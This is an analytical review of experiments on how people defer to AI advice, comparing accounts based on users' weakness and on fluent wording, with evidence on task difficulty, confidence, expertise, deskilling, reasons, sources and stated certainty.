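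If anything, the students deferred too little. They could have been right on 70% of hard trials by always asking the algorithm and accepting its answer, but they were right on 61% in the second experiment and about 64% in the third. The researchers told one group in the third experiment that relying on the algorithm for hard trials would get them to 70%, but that group didn't ask reliably more often than the group without the hint. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have hoped to get better at the task by practising.

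These students knew roughly how good they were, because they had practised with feedback, and they knew exactly how accurate the algorithm was. People seldom know either when they use a chatbot. Nobody has marked the electrician's answers on tenancy law or told her how often the assistant gets it right. The experiment shows that people can defer more on hard questions when they have this information, but not that they do so without it.

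### Self-confidence and written advice

Colombatto and colleagues tested written advice from a chatbot, which leaves more room for style than a number or an arrow. In their experiment, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and before each one rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's. The researchers didn't vary how hard the events were to plan.

Participants asked for advice on 81% of events. The odds of asking were about one-fifth as high when self-confidence was one standard deviation higher, and about five times as high when confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher. Neither effect depended on the other.

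Confidence made much less difference to how much of the AI's advice people used than to whether they asked for it. Colombatto and colleagues scored each plan's similarity to the AI's text from 0 to 1. One standard deviation more self-confidence lowered the score by 0.03, and one standard deviation more confidence in the AI raised it by 0.02. People who felt able to plan the event themselves were much less likely to ask, but those who did ask borrowed nearly as much as everyone else. The weakness account doesn't obviously predict this. Perhaps people are tempted to copy a polished plan however much they know about camping, which would fit the fluency account, or perhaps copying is just less work than writing. The measure may also be too coarse to detect real differences, since any two plans for the same event will share a lot of wording.

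People who chose to ask for advice may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, so in a second study Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned which of 300 participants would see it. They had secretly deleted three important steps from the AI's plans. Participants who saw the advice included 18% of the deleted steps in their own plans, compared with 25% for those who planned alone. More confident planners included more of these steps, but seeing the advice reduced the share included by about the same amount at every level of confidence. This may count against the idea that people defer most when they feel least confident, since one might then expect the advice to hurt the least confident planners most. But the researchers didn't randomize confidence, and a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

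Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, also measured both kinds of confidence, but had people decide whether to rely on the AI before they saw its answer. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In every round, they either answered for themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them, and then learned the correct answer. When both kinds of confidence were analysed together, ten more points of belief in the AI's accuracy, on a 0–100 scale, raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, while ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The paper's introduction says that self-confidence no longer mattered once beliefs about the AI were taken into account, but its results show that it still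 did.

How confident people said they were before starting a task did not reliably predict whether they handed the first question to the AI. It predicted their decisions only over the course of the task, when they were shown the correct answer after every round. Vague doubts about a subject may affect deference less than having just got a question wrong.

Participants handed over travel plans and picture questions more often than grammar tasks, probably because the AI was doing better on them. The researchers had made the AI right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and participants could see these differences in the feedback. The result therefore doesn't show that participants found the travel and picture tasks harder.

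### What people expect of the AI on hard questions

Someone who finds a question hard may assume that the AI will struggle with it too. If the electrician thinks this about deposits, her doubts about the AI could cancel out her doubts about herself, leaving her no more likely to defer. So whether people defer more on harder questions depends partly on whether they expect an AI to find the same questions hard.

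The delegation experiment suggests that people's expectations are less specific than this. For every ten points higher that participants rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three points higher at the start of the next. A rational user would start afresh with each new kind of task, since an AI's skill with pictures is little evidence of its skill with grammar. Biswas and colleagues also calculated how far each success or failure should have shifted participants' beliefs, and found that they shifted only about half that far. If the electrician forms her expectations this way, good advice about cables will make her somewhat readier to accept advice about deposits, and it will take more than a few bad answers to change her mind. Such a general expectation raises deference on easy and hard subjects alike, so it doesn't make people defer more as questions get harder.

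In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether it matters which tasks the AI fails at. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complicated branching ones. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each one it drew correctly.

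People who had seen the tool make one mistake in ten bid an average of 27 cents for a chance to use it, compared with 24 cents after three mistakes and 21 cents after five. If they had expected it to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, that chance would have been worth 45 cents after one mistake and 25 cents after five. Its value would have fallen by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. This resembles the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found, although participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own instructions.

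Mistakes on easy and hard diagrams had similar effects. Anthis and colleagues had expected mistakes on easy ones to do more harm, because they are more surprising and make the tool seem less predictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy mistakes and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance. The difference was no larger after several mistakes. But people who had seen easy mistakes had slightly lower expectations of what AI could do for them. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid significantly less after five easy mistakes than after five hard ones.

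Liang and colleagues saw something similar among students who had asked an algorithm for help on easy trials early on. These students could see the right answer for themselves, so they could tell when the algorithm was wrong. Yet even those who had seen it make only mistakes on easy trials often later consulted it on hard ones. The researchers had warned them to expect mistakes, which may be why the mistakes did so little to deter them.

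Both results give moderate support to the claim that people defer more as questions get harder. If one silly mistake on an easy question destroyed people's trust in an AI's answers to hard ones, any tendency to rely on it for hard questions would be fragile. But the diagram experiment measured how much people would pay to use a tool, without the option of drawing the diagram by hand. Participants had no answer of their own to give up, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have deferred more on the harder diagrams.

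### Hard questions with wrong answers

The experiments that showed most clearly how deference changes with difficulty used advice without any prose. The planning study used prose but had no easy and hard versions of the task. In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues used written answers from a language model to questions about obscure details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, but all six questions were hard.

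The model nearly always got such details wrong, because people rarely write about them online. The five experiments had 314, 310, 812, 843 and 853 participants. In the first, people with access to the AI could consult it live. In the next three, participants chose whether to see AI answers that the researchers had saved earlier. In the last, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

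| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

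In every comparison, having an AI available nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. It made no obvious difference whether people had to ask for the AI's answer or were shown it automatically. Without an AI, people said "I don't know" less often in the second experiment than in the others. That experiment also asked them to rate their confidence after each question, which may have encouraged them to guess.

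With no money at stake, people without the AI rated their confidence in their answers at 29.6 out of 100 on average, and people with the AI rated theirs at 75.9. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Participants with the AI were therefore far more confident, even though their answers were far more likely to be wrong. Users who know little about a question may no longer feel unsure once they have read the AI's reply, so doubt may not prompt them to check it.

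Having money at stake helped a little. In the third experiment, people who stood to gain or lose money consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those who didn't. They also declined to answer more often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to make people decline to answer when an AI was available, but they found no reliable sign of this in any of the three experiments with payment.

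Even so, deferring cost participants money. A right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so answering paid only if participants were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, paid participants without an AI were right on 27% of questions, wrong on 32% and declined 41%, which works out to an average loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with the AI were right on 16%, wrong on 76% and declined 8%, for an average loss of about 36 cents.

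Participants knew very little and deferred a great deal, but these results don't strongly support the weakness account. That account says that people defer more where they are weaker, which a set of uniformly hard questions can't show. If the same participants had also followed the AI on easy questions that it got wrong, the results in the table would be the same. Marcoccia and colleagues write that the effect held for widely seen films as well as obscure ones, which suggests that knowing the film gave little protection, although someone can know a film well and still have no idea what colour the turtle was.

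The results also don't support the fluency account over its rival. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people decide they know enough to respond, but they never compared fluent answers with clumsy ones. They also list other possible explanations, namely that people trust the AI or see less downside to committing to an answer.

The fall in correct answers is more informative than the fall in "I don't know" because it shows that the AI's wrong answers affected people who would have been right on their own, not only those who would have declined to answer. In the third experiment, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 11% when no money was at stake. On average, people lost at least 17 of every 28 answers they would have got right on their own. The same calculation gives at least 18 of 28 in the second experiment and 20 of 27 in the fourth.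 Many of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, since a person can get the colour of a turtle right without remembering it. But some participants probably did remember and gave up what they knew, and others may have read the AI's answer before trying to remember.

The same figures allow a rough comparison between questions people felt they had no answer to and those they would have got right. In the third experiment, again without payment, the share of questions that people declined fell from 32% to 2% when an AI was available, so at least 94% of those refusals disappeared, as did at least 61% of the correct answers. The difference is in the direction the weakness account predicts, but both percentages are minimums, and the true rates could be closer together or even equal. People who stopped declining may also have made their own guess instead of adopting the AI's answer. The comparison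 does establish that deference wasn't confined to questions on which people had no answer, because they also lost more than half of the answers they would have got right.

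## Whether the people who know least defer most

People can defer more on questions they find hard even if those who know least about a subject don't defer most on it. Suppose an electrician and her apprentice both defer to an AI assistant more often when they feel less sure. On questions about cables, she is right 90% of the time, feels 90% sure, and switches to the assistant's answer in 10% of disagreements. He is right only 40% of the time but feels 95% sure, so he switches in 5%. On questions about deposits, both feel 30% sure, are right about 30% of the time, and switch in 70% of disagreements. Both defer more on deposits, which they know less about, but the apprentice defers less than the electrician on cables despite knowing less about them.

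The apprentice also defers less than he should. If the assistant were right about cables 80% of the time, he would do far better following it than trusting himself, but nothing prompts him to. The students Jones and colleagues tested were also overconfident, though less so.

Comparing people can also overstate how much a lack of knowledge increases deference, if those who know less happen to trust AI more whatever they ask it.

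### Trust and intelligence

Shaw and Nave ran the largest of these comparisons, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials across three experiments and a small online replication. Participants solved seven problems from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, where each problem has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. Such a problem might ask how long a hundred electricians need to wire a hundred sockets if two electricians can wire two sockets in two hours. The tempting answer is a hundred hours, but the correct answer is two hours.

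The optional chatbot, built on GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those who worked alone got 45.8% of problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, including problems on which they didn't consult it.

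The follow rates have a different denominator because they cover only the trials on which participants opened the chat. Participants did so on a little over half of the trials in the first two experiments.

| Experiment and condition | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
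| 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Participants followed a wrong AI answer on about 42% of the trials where the chat was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on only 52.8% of those trials, and the 80% in the first row covers only the trials where they opened it.

Even the 42% isn't a rate of deference, because participants gave no answer before they saw the chatbot's. The wrong answer was one that tempts people anyway, so some of those who "followed" it would have given it unaided. The accuracy figures allow a better estimate if we assume that people who opened the chat would otherwise have been right as often as those who worked alone, and that the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed. On those assumptions, people who opened it and saw a wrong answer were right about 19% of the time instead of 46%, so they gave up about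 three-fifths of the right answers they would have reached. When the chatbot was right, they replaced about 85% of the wrong answers they would have given. They deferred heavily, but did somewhat better than if they had accepted every answer.

The first assumption, that the people who asked were no weaker than the rest, bears directly on the knowledge claim. Shaw and Nave's later experiments give it some support. Participants could use the chatbot on six problems and worked alone on one other, placed at random among them. The scores of people who used the chatbot at most once can therefore be compared with everyone's unaided score.

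| Experiment and condition | Everyone, on the unaided problem | People who rarely used the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.5% |
| 2, 30 seconds per problem | 32.6% | 34.0% |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 44.7% |
| 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 64.6% |

The people who rarely asked AI scored above the average in each experiment, but never by more than five percentage points, and in the second experiment the difference was not reliable. The gap should have been larger if weak solvers had been the ones asking. The people who rarely asked also did no better on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. In the second experiment, they and the regular users both averaged about six out of 13. The two groups differed much more in how far they trusted AI.

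Once people had opened the chat, trust again mattered a great deal. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher in trust had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. But participants rated their trust only after finishing the problems, and some may have reported trusting the AI because they had just been agreeing with it for ten minutes.

By contrast, the odds of following a wrong answer were about three-quarters lower for people whose fluid intelligence was one standard deviation higher, again counting only trials with the chat open. This is some evidence that people who score lower defer more, though part of the link would appear even if they didn't.

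Two people can have the same switch rate but different follow rates. Suppose each gives in to half of the wrong chatbot answers that contradict their own. One can solve 80% of the problems unaided and the other 20%, and whenever they fail, they choose the same tempting wrong answer as the chatbot. Out of 100 problems on which the chatbot is wrong, the strong solver chooses its answer unaided on 20 and switches to it on 40 of the other 80, for a follow rate of 60%. The weak solver chooses it unaided on 80 and switches to it on 10 of the other 20, for a follow rate of 90%.

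In the first experiment, people who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, opened the chat less often and did better on trials where it was wrong. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer. Perhaps they opened it less because they prefer to solve problems themselves. That would fit the effort explanation better than the weakness explanation, since people can want to solve a problem without being able to.

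In the second experiment, neither intelligence nor need for cognition predicted how often people followed the AI. But that analysis combined right and wrong answers, so someone who follows more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones can still have an average overall rate. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their data and looked only at wrong answers that people had opened the chat to see, both traits predicted resistance. They compared people who followed the wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the problem. Strong solvers are more likely to do the latter, for the reason given above.

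The last row of the follow-rate table shows that effort affects how often people follow wrong answers. Half of the people in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. On trials with the chat open, they followed wrong answers 57.7% of the time, against 80.0% for the rest. Shaw and Nave assigned the payment and feedback at random, so the two halves should have been equally able, yet the paid half also did much better on the problem they solved alone. Some of what looks like low ability on these puzzles must be lack of effort, although the feedback may also have taught participants to watch for a trick.

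These experiments give reasonable support to the claim that less able reasoners more often end up with the chatbot's mistakes, but much weaker support to the claim that they defer more. A good part of the difference could come from mistakes they would have made anyway.

### Experience without greater accuracy

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating what people know from how expert they have reason to feel. The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online research platform who were not tutors. Everyone took a short lesson on praising students well, then judged whether a tutor's words to a student counted as effective praise. Effective praise here credits the student's effort, which "good job" does not do.

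Participants judged 20 replies without help and 20 with each of four versions of an AI's advice. The simplest version showed only the AI's verdict. In every set of 20, the AI was right on 16 replies and wrong on four. Chen and colleagues define overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong verdicts on which the participant was also wrong, and under-reliance as the share of its right verdicts on which the participant was wrong. Both rates can be calculated for the unaided set too, which shows how often people would have made the same mistakes without advice.

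| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI, all 20 replies | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Wrong on replies the AI misjudged, no AI shown | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong on replies the AI misjudged, verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong on replies the AI judged correctly, no AI shown | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong on replies the AI judged correctly, verdict shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Tutors' overreliance rate, the share of wrong AI verdicts they went along with, was 66.0%. They were wrong on 51.6% of the same kind of replies when they saw no AI verdict, so only the increase can be due to the AI's advice. Seeing the wrong verdict lowered their accuracy from 48.4% to 34.0%, which means they gave up about 30% of their right answers. Non-tutors gave up about 47% of theirs. When the AI was right, tutors corrected about 18% of their mistakes and non-tutors about 40%.

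Tutors therefore deferred less than non-tutors to both good and bad advice. They were no better at the task, so greater competence doesn't explain why they deferred less. Without the AI, they scored slightly lower than the non-tutors, though that difference could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues nevertheless give the usual interpretation, that experts trust themselves too much and novices trust the AI too much.

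A likelier reason is that they felt qualified to disagree. This is a guess, because nobody asked them how confident they were, but it agrees with Wolczynski and colleagues' view that how competent people feel matters more than how competent they are. The groups also differed in age, with tutors averaging 22 and non-tutors 39, and people who do paid online studies may have their own habits about following instructions. A difference in carefulness is a less likely explanation, because the two groups spent about the same time on each reply.

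The tutors would have scored higher by deferring to the AI more, but they had a professional reason not to notice this. The AI was right 80% of the time, so anyone who copied every verdict would have scored 80%. With the verdict shown, non-tutors scored 74.2% and tutors 70.3%, barely above what tutors scored alone. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the reply that it classified as good praise, the gap widened, with non-tutors at 76.2% and tutors at 70.7%.

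### Experts and wrong advice

Experts also turn down good advice, though not often. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players, several of whom had appeared on national game shows. The players formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI systems that other people had built for the competition. Some questions followed the judge-advisor design, with the team as the judge. The team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

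Over 1,440 such answers, the teams were right 42.6% of the time at first and 81.4% at the end. An AI picked at random would have been right 59.2% of the time, so the players were not simply copying. Using their paper's definitions, Gor and colleagues report under-reliance in 3.7% of the cases in which the team was wrong and at least one AI had the right answer, and overreliance in 1.5% of the cases in which the team was right and at least one AI was wrong.

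Both rates are very low. On those definitions, they come to about 20 missed answers and fewer than ten abandoned ones, so the difference between them is based on few events. The rates are also hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. Teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which would leave 5.6% missed, and when the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams switched only 45% of the time. It seems safe to conclude that these players were more likely to miss good advice than to follow bad advice, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

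Teams kept wrong answers mainly when something seemed to confirm them. When one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other gave the right answer, the team stayed wrong in 60.7% of cases. Similarly, if the apprentice asked two assistants about his cable and one repeated his bad rule of thumb, he would probably take this as proof that he was right, even though a second opinion with the same error is very weak evidence.

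Gor and colleagues write that strong teams were especially prone to this because expertise made them too sure of their first answers. In their comparison of the nine teams, one strong team relied on the AIs too little and one weak team too much, as the knowledge claim predicts, but the teams in the middle had the best balance. Elsewhere the paper describes the most skilled players as better calibrated. Nine teams are too few to settle whether the people who know least defer most.

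The results were similar in the other half of the game, where the first player to buzz could answer. The AIs could buzz too, and a team could mute an AI it didn't trust before hearing its answer. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. The exception was a strong team that muted too much and lost points its AIs would have won.

Within the tournament, however, players deferred most where they felt weakest. When a team had no first answer or was unsure of it, which happened about half the time, it adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of cases, and the AI was right in 73.4% of them. One of the researchers, also a quiz player, judged each team's confidence from video recordings, so this measure is rough. Even so, it shows how the difficulty claim can hold among people who, as a group, err on the side of ignoring advice.

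Quiz players know when they don't know something, because the game penalizes bluffing. Doctors are under more pressure to have an answer, and their expertise doesn't fully protect them from wrong AI advice. Gor and colleagues cite *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, as showing that physicians reading medical images changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions. That doesn't show whether specialists defer less than novices. To test this, researchers would have to give both groups the same wrong advice and know how each would have done without it.

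Accuracy without the AI matters because specialists have more right answers to lose. Suppose an AI is wrong about 100 scans. A specialist would have read 90 of them correctly and a trainee 50, and each defers to the AI on half of the scans they would have read correctly. They defer at the same rate, but the specialist loses 45 correct readings and the trainee only 25. A study that counted only final mistakes would make the trainee seem more harmed by the advice, because the trainee ends with 75 mistakes and the specialist with 55.

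### Skill with AI

A person can know a subject well without being skilled at working with an AI, and vice versa. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied skill in using AI, which they call fluency. They sampled about 27,000 English conversations from public records of ChatGPT use between May 2023 and July 2025. Their main analysis covers 20,969 of these, after they removed two large batches of unusual use.

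A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each user's skill from the transcript. Users with the highest grade worked with the AI step by step, questioning and refining its replies, in 93% of their conversations. Users with the lowest grade did so in under 1% of theirs, and mostly accepted the first reply and ended the conversation.

Other models then checked the conversations for signs of failure. They found some in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. The difference is probably in large part because skilled users attempted harder tasks. But 85.6% of the failures among the least skilled users were invisible, meaning that nothing the user wrote gave any sign of a problem, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled.

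Those two percentages are shares of failures, and the groups failed at very different rates. As a share of all conversations, invisible failures come to about 21% for the least skilled users and 14% for the most skilled, a much narrower gap than the one between 85.6% and 22.1%.

These findings don't establish that people who know least about AI defer to it most, because the grading model judged skill partly by whether users challenged the AI's replies. Passive acceptance was the strongest single mark of a low grade, so the grading itself links low skill to passive acceptance. An invisible failure also isn't always deference, since someone who sees that an answer is useless may close the window without objecting, just as someone who believes it would.

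The transcripts also don't show what users knew about the subjects they raised. The electrician might accept a reply about cables without comment because she can see that it's right, and argue at length about deposits because she can't tell whether the reply is right. Potts and Sudhof say they did not measure this kind of expertise. Their results are better evidence about how people use chatbots than about whether people defer more when they know less.

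### Whether deference produces weakness

Deferring to AI could make people weaker at a task, but all these comparisons assume that the weakness comes first. If the electrician lets the assistant size her cables for a year, she may get worse at doing it herself. A researcher who then tests her would find a weak user who defers a lot, but the deference would have caused the weakness.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the first step of this. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that had the solutions ready. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant got 57% of these right, while people who had worked alone got 73%. The first group also skipped more problems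 (20% against 11%), although wrong answers carried no penalty.

That comparison was flawed. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. But such people could pass this test with the assistant's answers, so the AI group probably kept more weak solvers. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before anyone had access to the AI. Among the 585 people who remained, the effect was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The AI group again skipped slightly more problems, but this time the difference could have been chance.

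At the end, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The starting scores below are calculated from their final scores and the paper's average changes, so they could be off by a point.

| How people used the AI | Number | Solved at the start | Solved at the end, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 75% | 65% |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 71% | 76% |
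| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 76% | 77% |

The pre-test scores are some evidence against the claim that people who know least defer most. People who later asked the AI for answers had scored about as well as everyone else, and slightly better than those who asked for hints, so they weren't asking because they were worse at the one-step fractions in the pre-test. Some may have been weaker at the later three-step problems, which the pre-test didn't cover.

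By the end, the people who asked for answers were the weakest group. A researcher who tested people only then would have found that heavy users knew least, and might have concluded that they used the AI because they knew little. The table doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the drop, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for answers may have cared least about the task, and so tried least once they were on their own. Comparing the whole AI group with the people without AI does show a causal effect, a loss of six percentage points.

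It's also unclear whether anyone lost a skill they had. In the second experiment, people without the AI got 11 practice problems, while people who copied its answers got hardly any practice. Those who copied may have failed to improve rather than gotten worse. The test also came moments after the assistant was removed, when some people may have been annoyed or out of rhythm. If the loss disappeared by the next day, it would not make anyone a weak user for long.

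Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 colonoscopy study led by Krzysztof Budzyń as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI can become worse at diagnosing without it. The study was observational, so other changes in the doctors' work could have contributed.

Deference and low competence could also reinforce each other. A person who copies the AI's answers gets less practice, becomes less able and less confident, and so copies more. In that case, a single survey of users would find a strong link between the two, but could not show how much of it came from low competence at the start. To find out, a researcher would have to measure competence before people get the AI, assign access at random, and test them again without it weeks or months later. Even in a one-hour experiment, the pre-test has to come before the first piece of advice, or the AI will already have changed the competence being measured.

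## How smooth and confident wording changes deference

If the fluency account is right, rewording the assistant's reply should change how often the electrician adopts it, even if she learns nothing more about cables or deposits. Researchers have tested this by varying the answers people see, but most changed more than the smoothness of the prose, so their results are better evidence about reasons and stated certainty than about fluency.

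### Four features of an answer

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency." *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites research going back to the 1970s on how people use it as a sign of truth. A sentence might be easier to read because the type is darker or because the reader has seen it before. Neither makes the sentence more likely to be correct, but the reader may notice only that it was easy to read.

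AI-written text tends to be fluent in this sense. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI, and found the AI's easier to read about 70% of the time. They also tended to assume a person had written the more readable one.

People may call an answer polished because it is easy to read, long, supported by reasons, or confident. Only ease of reading is fluency in the narrow sense. Suppose the assistant tells the electrician that her landlord has 14 days to return the deposit. It could make the reply easier to read by using shorter sentences, or longer by repeating the point. It could also add a reason, such as the rule that sets the limit and the date from which the 14 days run, or say that it is certain.

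These features also differ in their value as evidence, because the reason gives her something to check and the repetition doesn't. But they are hard to vary separately, because a reply with more reasons is also longer and probably sounds more certain.

### Reasons, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested how an AI's reasons affect people's reliance on it. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting data from 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from an AI called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared. Theta was right on half of the questions. Some replies were a single sentence, while others added a paragraph of reasons, links to three sources, or both. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of reply shown with each question.

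| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no sources, adding reasons to its answers raised people's agreement by 11 percentage points if it was right and by nearly five if it was wrong. Reasons for right answers prevented about a third of the mistakes people would have made after seeing the answer alone, while reasons for wrong answers misled people on about a fifth of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When Theta was wrong, reasons also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

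The percentages in the table show how often participants agreed with Theta, not how often they deferred to it, because they gave no answer of their own first. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so many participants would have given Theta's wrong answers anyway. This probably explains why people agreed with its bare answers more often when those answers were wrong. The differences between the rows are more informative, since the form of the reply caused them.

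Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding them to a bare answer raised agreement with Theta by six points when the answer was right and lowered it by ten when the answer was wrong. Even so, when Theta was wrong, people's average confidence in their final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click them. Some of that difference may exist because careful people were more likely to click. The links in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites other research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

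The best kind of reply depends on how often the AI is right. Theta's replies with sources alone produced the most correct answers overall, but Theta was right only half the time. If people responded in the same way to a more accurate AI, replies with both reasons and sources would produce more correct answers than replies with sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the reasons given were contradictory. Three of the twelve paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote in support of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, it wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory replies, compared with 83.3% of the wrong replies whose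 reasons were consistent. This is weaker evidence than the comparison in the table, because the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random. They occurred on three particular questions, which people may have known more about.

If the contradictions did cause the drop, at least some participants must have been following the argument, because a paragraph can contradict itself and still be easy to read. Fluency alone therefore can't explain how people judged these replies. Yet most still agreed with the contradictory ones. Spotting the Brazilian error takes a rough division and no knowledge of South America, so people may have missed it more from lack of effort than from lack of knowledge.

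### Length and belief in the answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked whether readers can judge how likely a model is to be right. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. These probabilities give some indication of which answers are correct, but the text the model writes usually doesn't show them. The researchers had people read a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the chance that the answer was correct.

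One way to score these estimates is to measure how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' estimates matched the models' actual accuracy less closely than the models' own probabilities did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

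In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw answers in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three lengths. The shortest answers had about nine words and gave no reasons. Typical lengths were 24 to 34 words for the medium answers and 64 to 115 for the longest, depending on the model.

People believed the answers more when the model sounded surer and when the answers were longer. But longer answers didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. By the same measure, they scored 54% with the long answers and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

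The shortest answers also lacked reasons, so length alone may not explain this result, though it is often described as an effect of length. Comparing the middle and long versions is closer to a test of length, since both gave reasons. People believed the long versions more, but the evidence for this was weaker, and the extra words may have included extra reasons.

Changing the stated certainty could also change the content of an answer. When the model was asked to sound unsure about a question in which two carts collide and stick together, it suggested that they might not be moving in the same direction. A reader who knew some physics would have doubted that reasoning even if it had sounded confident. The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they contain only the answer and the statement of certainty.

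Believing an answer is also different from deferring to it. The electrician might think there is only a 55% chance that the assistant is right about the deposit and still adopt its answer because she trusts her own hunch even less. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer, and 82% of their choices matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

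People who felt knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who thought they would get more than half of the questions on a topic right with those who expected to do worse. For one model, the first group scored 60% at telling right answers from wrong ones and the second scored 58%, which is not a reliable difference. However, participants rated themselves only at the end, and few had specialist knowledge.

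The researchers then selected the cases in which the model's stated certainty matched its own probabilities. Readers were better at judging whether the model's answers were right in those cases, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing what to replace it with, which is a problem for any warning that expresses doubt.

### Phrases of certainty and doubt

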